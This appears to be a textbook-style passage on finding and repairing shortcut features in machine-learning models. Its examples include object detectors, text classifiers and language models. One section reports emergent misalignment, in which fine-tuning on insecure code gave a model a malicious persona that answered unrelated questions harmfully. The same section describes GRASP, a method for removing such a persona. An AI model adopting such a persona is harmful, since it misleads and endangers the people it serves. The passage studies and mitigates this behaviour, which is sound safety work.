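Such a record needs enough cases to be informative. If the model was right for 18 of 20 similar patients, its true accuracy for such patients could be from about 68% to 99%, at 95% confidence. Somebody also has to decide which patients count as similar. A record from the hospital that supplied the training data would include correct predictions that relied on shortcuts specific to that hospital. A hospital should therefore build the record from its own patients, using diagnoses that doctors confirmed without relying on the model.

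## Correcting a model once the fault is known

Removing a shortcut from a model is better than asking every doctor who uses the model to watch for it. Premise 5 is that developers can remove a known fault and check that it is gone. Removing the fault can be difficult because the training data that produced it usually still rewards it, and checking can be difficult because ordinary test data can't show whether a repair has worked.

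### The debugging cycle

In *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations*, Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar (2021) studied a model that detects objects in photographs. They trained it on COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes in which annotators have outlined the objects. The model detected 86.6% of tennis rackets in photographs that also showed a person, but only 41.2% in those that did not. An obvious hypothesis is that it used the person as evidence of a racket.

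A counterfactual edit can test whether a model relies on people to detect tennis rackets before anyone tries to fix it. When the researchers hid the people in photographs that contained both a person and a racket, the model's answer about the racket changed 63% of the time. A heat map alone could have misled them. For one photograph, the map suggested that the model was not using the person, but the model missed the racket when the person was hidden and still reported one when only the racket was removed.

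The next step is to find out where the fault came from. In COCO, 99% of the photographs with a tennis racket contain a person, compared with 54% of all photographs. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* calls this a world-induced correlation, which collecting more photographs in the same way would not remove.

A correlation in the data isn't always the cause, however. The same model relied on people to detect toothbrushes, although people were no more common in photographs with toothbrushes than in the rest. In a controlled experiment with 13 pairs of objects, a nearly perfect correlation in the training data caused little or no loss of accuracy for five of the pairs. Balancing the data may therefore not remove the fault.

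After changing the data or the training, the developer has to test the model where the cue no longer predicts the label. Plumb and colleagues divide the photographs into four groups, depending on whether they contain a racket, a person, both or neither. If r is the share of photographs with a racket, the balanced accuracy is

r · (a₁ + a₂)/2 + (1 − r) · (a₃ + a₄)/2

where a₁ is the accuracy on photographs with both, a₂ with only a racket, a₃ with only a person and a₄ with neither. On ordinary test data, where 99% of rackets come with people, the model would find about 86% of the rackets. If half of them came with people, it would find about 64%.

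The formula weights the groups, so a developer needs enough photographs of each kind but not a perfectly balanced collection. Plumb and colleagues added photographs from Google Images until every group had at least 30. They tested on unedited photographs because a model trained on edited ones might have learned to recognise the editing.

### Removing words

The simplest repair is to delete a bad feature and retrain the model. Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether people with no machine-learning experience could do this for the newsgroup classifier, which had scored 57.3% on web pages about atheism and Christianity.

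Ten online workers each saw ten messages with explanations of up to ten words, and marked the words that the classifier should not use. The researchers deleted each worker's words and retrained, which gave ten classifiers. They repeated the process with five new workers for each classifier, which produced 50 classifiers, and then did so again to produce 250. Repeating the process matters because a retrained classifier can start to rely on other bad words, as happened with the names of frequent posters after the message headers were removed. The next worker can see those words in the new explanations and remove them too.

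The workers improved the classifier's accuracy on the web pages, which they had never seen. They did better when submodular pick chose the messages than when the messages were random, and the classifiers' accuracies became more similar with each round. Each round took 3.6 minutes on average, so a path of three workers took just under 11 minutes. A path removed about 200 words with submodular pick and 157 with random messages. At least half of the workers chose 174 of the 200 words removed with submodular pick, and all of them chose 68.

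Both groups saw explanations, so the experiment doesn't show how well people would have done with a plain list of the classifier's vocabulary. The task also suited this kind of repair unusually well, because each bad feature was a separate word that anyone could recognise and a program could delete. It would have been harder to remove signs of the hospital from the pneumonia X-rays.

A successful repair can also look like a failure in the usual tests. When the researchers cleaned the newsgroup data themselves, held-out accuracy fell.

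### Editing the training photographs

An image model receives only pixels, so a developer can't delete "person" as an input feature. SPIRE, a method by Plumb and colleagues, instead edits the training photographs so that the presence of a person no longer predicts a racket. It uses the object outlines in the COCO dataset to cut objects out of photographs or paste them in.

The example uses 200 photographs, half of which contain the object to detect. In the table, that object is a racket, and the table compares SPIRE with an older method that removes either the racket or the person at random from each photograph.

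| Photographs with | Original | After SPIRE | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racket and person | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Racket only | 10 | 90 | 55 |
| Person only | 10 | 90 | 55 |
| Neither | 90 | 90 | 110 |

In the original data, 90% of photographs with a person contain a racket, compared with 10% of those without. Random removal narrows the gap to 62% against 33%, so the presence of a person still helps predict a racket. With SPIRE, both figures are 50%.

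Editing can also create a new shortcut. If the researchers had only covered the people in racket photographs with grey boxes, every grey box would have appeared in a photograph with a racket. SPIRE therefore also removes rackets from photographs with people, and adds each object to photographs that had neither. In this example, a racket appears in half of the photographs with something removed and half of those with something added.

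The researchers tested the method on several tasks. The table gives the average precision, a score that reaches 100 if the model ranks every picture in the category above every picture outside it.

| Task | Ordinary test, before and after | Balanced test, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Runway or street | 95.0, 92.8 | 48.9, 83.2 |
| Objects in COCO | 64.1, 63.7 | 46.2, 47.3 |
| Malignant or benign skin lesion | 78.3, 78.8 | 71.0, 76.4 |

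The repair worked very well on the runway model, which had relied on aeroplanes. The COCO result is more typical of what a developer faces, because the researchers tried to fix 29 faults in one model at once. The difference in detection between pictures with and without the misleading object shrank by only 14% on average. The repaired model's scores also rose somewhat on two other collections that show objects in unusual settings, from 38.9 to 41.3 on one and from 20.3 to 20.7 on the other.

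The skin-lesion model had learned to use brightly coloured stickers on the skin. That result is less certain because the collection had too few malignant lesions with stickers, so the researchers had to test on edited pictures.

### Penalising wrong reasons

Another approach leaves the data alone and changes what training rewards. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, add a penalty that applies when the model's output is sensitive to features that a person has marked as irrelevant. Training minimises

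Σₙ Σₖ −yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σ_d (A_nd · ∂/∂x_nd Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

- The first term is for right answers. For example n and category k, yₙₖ is 1 if the example belongs to the category and 0 otherwise, and ŷₙₖ is the probability the model gives it. The term grows as the model gives the right category a lower probability.
- The second is for right reasons. A_nd is 1 if a person has marked feature d as irrelevant in example n, and 0 otherwise. The derivative measures how much a small change in that feature would affect the model's log probabilities. Features that nobody has marked add nothing.
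- The third keeps the model's parameters θ small, which is a common way to reduce overfitting.

The numbers λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the two penalties. In most of the experiments, λ₁ was 1,000, which made the first two terms similar in size.

In a simple model with two categories, if a marked feature has weight w and one category has probability p, the expression in brackets is w(1 − 2p). If w is 2 and p is 0.9, its square is 2.56, and multiplying by 1,000 gives a penalty of 2,560. The first term is only about 0.1 if the model's answer is right. Training will therefore push w close to zero if the model can predict the answer from other features.

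The marks can differ between examples, so a feature can be irrelevant in one picture and relevant in another. The researchers prefer this gradual penalty to deleting features because people's marks may be imprecise.

Ross and colleagues tested the penalty on handwritten digits with a grey square in a random corner. The shade of the square depended on the digit in training but was random in the test. An ordinary network was 99.6% accurate in training and 55% accurate in the test. The same kind of network scored 96% on test digits without the squares. Explanations revealed the problem, and Ross and colleagues report that the penalty overcame it.

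In a simpler experiment, a network could sort tiny coloured images correctly either by checking whether the four corners matched or by checking whether three pixels in the top row all differed. It always learned the corner rule, but switched to the other rule when the researchers marked the corners as irrelevant. The switch took about 1,000 marked images, or only 50 if every small batch of training images included some of them.

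### Corrections from users

People can correct explanations while the model is learning, instead of marking features before training. *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (Teso and Kersting, 2018) describes one such method, CAIPI. The program picks an example whose label would be informative, predicts the label, and shows the user the prediction with a LIME explanation. If the prediction is wrong, the user supplies the right label. If it is right but the explanation includes irrelevant features, the user marks them.

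CAIPI turns each mark into new training examples by copying the original example. Each copy keeps the original label, but the marked feature is deleted, randomised or replaced by its value in another example of the same class. If the user marks two words and the program makes five copies for each, it adds ten examples and retrains. Unlike the gradient penalty, this method works with any kind of model. Teso and Kersting report that corrections improved both predictions and explanations in their experiments.

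Copies that each change only one marked word may not correct the classifier. Suppose it predicts "atheism" whenever a message contains "Posting" or "Host". A user marks both words in a message about atheism, and the program deletes one of them from each copy. Every copy still contains the other word, so the classifier already labels all ten correctly and training has no errors to correct. Changing all the marked parts at once, as Teso and Kersting do in an example with sudoku puzzles, would avoid this. Replacing a feature with its value from the same class can also fail if the whole class shares the cue.

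In CAIPI, users also don't correct the explanation when the prediction is wrong, because the explanation is assumed to be wrong too. The acoustic guitar that Inception mistook for an electric one is a counterexample, because the fretboard was a sensible feature to use.

The quality of corrections depends on the people who make them, and earlier research suggested that the order in which people see a model's mistakes can distort their judgment of it. In a 2021 study by Nourani and colleagues, participants used a system they could not correct. Those who first saw it do well relied on it too much later, while those who first saw it fail underestimated it.

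*Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of this with 713 people who could make corrections. Each blurred photograph contained a face and a box marking where a program had supposedly found it. Participants had six seconds to confirm the box or move it. In the first experiment, everyone judged the same 40 photographs in different orders, and the box was correct in 60% of them. The share of correct boxes rose from 40% in the first half to 80% in the second for one group, fell from 80% to 40% for another, and stayed at 60% for a third.

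The order in which people saw the program's errors made almost no difference to the quality of their corrections. Their final boxes covered an average of 76%, 76% and 75% of the true area in the three groups. The clearest effect was on difficult photographs with wrong boxes, where people who had seen most of the errors early kept 19% of the wrong area, compared with 24% in the other groups. In the second experiment, participants believed the program had been updated between two sessions, and its performance in the first did not affect how much they agreed with it in the second.

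The difficulty of the photographs mattered much more than their order. Participants' boxes covered 88% of the true area in easy photographs and 62% in difficult ones. In difficult photographs, participants also moved many correct boxes. If radiologists did the same with faint signs of disease, their corrections could teach a model to ignore something useful. However, Pesenti and colleagues used an invented program, so they measured the corrections but not their effect on a model.

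### Switching off features in a language model

For a language model, a person can judge internal features instead of parts of the input. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) uses sparse autoencoders to find the features that affect a particular output and draws them as a graph. In its repair method, SHIFT, a person marks the features that should not matter for the task, and the program switches those features off.

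*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes how this works for a classifier that reads a text about someone and decides whether the person is, say, a doctor or a nurse. The classifier may rely on the person's gender. Someone who examines the graph might find a feature that is active on feminine pronouns and mark it. In the notation used earlier for autoencoders, switching off feature i changes the model's internal activity from h to

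h − aᵢdᵢ

where aᵢ is the feature's activity and dᵢ is the column of W_dec that belongs to it. The rest of the network then runs as usual on the changed activity.

Marks and colleagues report that a classifier generalised better after a person removed the irrelevant features in this way. The method is attractive because the person judges a list of features once instead of marking thousands of texts. It also doesn't require a collection of texts in which gender and profession are unrelated, which may be hard to find.

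This repair works only if the features represent what the person thinks they represent. A feature that seems to detect feminine pronouns might also help the model keep track of who the text is about, and other features might carry the same information about gender. To check the repair, a developer could swap the pronouns and first names in each text and count how often the predicted profession changes.

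### Tracing a phrase to the training data

Sometimes the best way to fix a model is to find the training data responsible for the fault and correct it. Influence functions can rank training examples by their influence on a single prediction. Jiang and colleagues instead searched for patterns across the data used to fine-tune Tulu-3, a language model based on Llama 3.1 8B. Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen dataset.

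They ran 10,000 pairs of prompts and responses through a sparse autoencoder and looked for features in the prompts that went together with unrelated features in the responses. Their measure was

log[ P(i, j) / (P(i) · P(j)) ] / −log P(i, j)

where P(i) and P(j) are the shares of pairs with each feature and P(i, j) is the share with both. It is 1 if the features always occur together and 0 if they are independent. For example, if one feature occurs in 5% of the pairs, the other in 4%, and both in 3%, the score is 0.77. To avoid obvious results, such as "dog" going with "pet", the researchers kept only pairs of features whose labels had different meanings.

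The search found that mathematics, lists and mathematical formatting in the prompt were correlated with the word "hope" in the response. The researchers read the examples and found responses to mathematical problems that contained the sentence "I hope it is correct." A language model they had asked to look for correlations in the same data had missed this one.

They then tested whether Tulu-3 had learned the habit by giving it new prompts with different combinations of features. It used the phrase for mathematical problems and for some programming problems that had several parts and involved a character, but less often for simpler programming problems. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which Meta had fine-tuned from the same base model, never used it. The phrase came from a formatting instruction given to the model that had generated some of the training data.

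The phrase is harmless, but the example is a good illustration of how to trace a fault, because the researchers used a pattern in the data to make a prediction about new prompts and then checked it. The direct fix would be to delete the sentence from the training responses and fine-tune again. The habit's disappearance would also confirm the cause.

### Blocking a bad direction during fine-tuning

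Some faults come from the fine-tuning data as a whole, so deleting a single sentence won't fix them. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code also made it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. This did not happen when the training data gave an educational reason for the same code, which suggests that the model had learned a malicious persona along with the code.

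In *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (May 2026), Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues proposed a way to remove such a persona without first knowing what it is. They treat each training example as pushing the model's weights in some direction and make three assumptions about these pushes.

- The unwanted trait pushes the weights in the same direction in every example, though more strongly in some than in others.
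- The task is complex, so its pushes are spread over many directions of roughly equal strength. Writing insecure code, for instance, involves many kinds of security flaw.
- The trait surprises the original model, so its average push is much stronger than that of the task.

If these hold, the strongest single direction in the total change to the weights should be the trait. Let α be the average strength of the trait's push, μ the size of the task's average push, and r the number of directions over which the task is spread. The match between the direction found and the true one is at least

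1 − 2μ/(α√r)

minus a sampling error that shrinks as the data grows. A perfect match is 1. If the trait is ten times as strong as the task and the task covers 25 directions, the match is at least 0.96. If the two are equally strong and the task covers four directions, the formula guarantees nothing.

The method, called GRASP, first fine-tunes the model normally and finds this direction in each part of the network. It then discards the fine-tuned model and fine-tunes the original again, this time removing the part of each update that points in the bad direction. If an update were (3, 4) and the bad direction were (1, 0), the model would receive (0, 4). GRASP therefore keeps whatever the original model already represented in that direction, which may be useful, and only prevents fine-tuning from adding to it.

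The researchers tested GRASP on a coding model with 32 billion parameters, using 100 answers to each of eight general questions. They compared GRASP with a version that found the direction from answers labelled as misaligned or aligned. The model had been trained to write code with security flaws, and the task score is the share of its code that contained one.

| Training | Misaligned, all answers | Misaligned, coherent answers only | Task score |
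|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 59.1% | 4.0% | 93.9% |
| Labelled direction, one pass through the data | 1.0% | 0.6% | 78.8% |
| Labelled direction, two passes | 9.8% | 3.3% | 93.6% |
| GRASP, two passes | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.2% |
| GRASP, three passes | 0.0% | 0.0% | 92.3% |

GRASP removed the misalignment in this test and kept nearly all of the task performance, but the test's eight questions cover few of the situations in which a model might misbehave.

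In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a small model on financial advice from Reddit, 70% of it from right-leaning documents. The probability of a right-leaning answer to unrelated political questions rose from 0.336 to 0.473 with ordinary fine-tuning and to 0.397 with GRASP. The financial advice scored 0.77 out of 5 for quality with ordinary fine-tuning and 0.99 with GRASP. The original model had scored 1.69, so by this measure both kinds of fine-tuning made the advice worse.

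Gilligan-Lee and colleagues chose data for which their assumptions were plausible. If a fault is subtle, the strongest direction might belong to the task, and the method would then block something the model needs to learn. They recommend inspecting the direction and judging whether it is worth removing, so the method still needs a person who can recognise a fault. GRASP also can't remove a bias that the model had before fine-tuning.

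### When the model finds another shortcut

A repaired model may start relying on a different cue. The newsgroup classifier switched from headers to names, and the network that sorted coloured images from the corners to the top row. In the fine-tuning experiment, misalignment returned on the second pass with the labelled direction. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues attribute this to the model finding new directions for the same persona.

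A model that stops relying on one cue may start relying on another, and a test that balances only the first cue won't reveal this. For example, a detector that stops using people to find rackets and starts using tennis courts could do well on photographs of courts with nobody on them. Developers should explain the repaired model's predictions again and repeat the edits for any new cue they notice. They should also test on data from a different source, such as the web pages used for the newsgroup classifier, because several shortcuts can fail at once on such data.

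Ross and colleagues propose searching for the alternatives deliberately. They train one model, mark the features it relied on most, and penalise the next model for using them. They repeat this until accuracy falls or the explanations stop changing. An expert can then choose among the models. With the coloured images, the first two models used the two valid rules and the third did no better than guessing. Real data may contain many more usable cues, so there could be many models to choose from.

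### When only the explanation improves

A penalty on explanations can change the explanations without changing what the model relies on. In the saturated two-word rule from earlier, both gradients are zero when "Posting" and "Host" are both present. The gradient penalty is then zero even if a person has marked both words, and the prediction still depends entirely on them.

Once developers have trained a model to produce good gradient maps, a good gradient map is no longer independent evidence that the model is sound. To test the repair, they need to repeat the edit that confirmed the fault. If hiding people changed the racket detector's answer 63% of the time before the repair and still changes it about 60% of the time afterwards, the repair has failed, even if the new heat maps look sensible.

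Plumb and colleagues compared SPIRE with five earlier repair methods, including the gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues. Of the five, only the two that edited the training data substantially reduced the differences in accuracy between pictures with and without the misleading object. The comparison comes from SPIRE's own developers, but it is a good reason not to assume that a penalty has worked.

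### When some groups do worse

A repair can also reduce the gap between groups by making the model worse on the group it handled better. Suppose it lowered the detection of rackets from 86.6% to 70% in photographs with people and raised it from 41.2% to 50% in those without. The gap would shrink from 45.4 percentage points to 20, but the average detection rate of the two groups would fall from 63.9% to 60%. Similarly, the two earlier data-editing methods reduced the gaps but also lowered balanced accuracy unless the original correlation was very strong.

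To detect this, developers have to report each group's accuracy before and after the repair, and each group has to be large enough to reveal a drop. With 30 pictures and an accuracy near 50%, the margin of error is about 18 points either way, so developers could miss a 10-point drop. For a medical model, the groups should include patients for whom the removed feature may have been useful.

Removing a feature can be the wrong repair if the feature matters but the model uses it in the wrong direction. If developers deleted asthma from the pneumonia model, the model would give asthmatic patients the same risk as other patients with the same measurements. Measuring accuracy on the old hospital records could not reveal this mistake. Developers could find it with a counterfactual edit, because adding asthma to a patient's record should raise the predicted risk but would leave this model's prediction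 unchanged.
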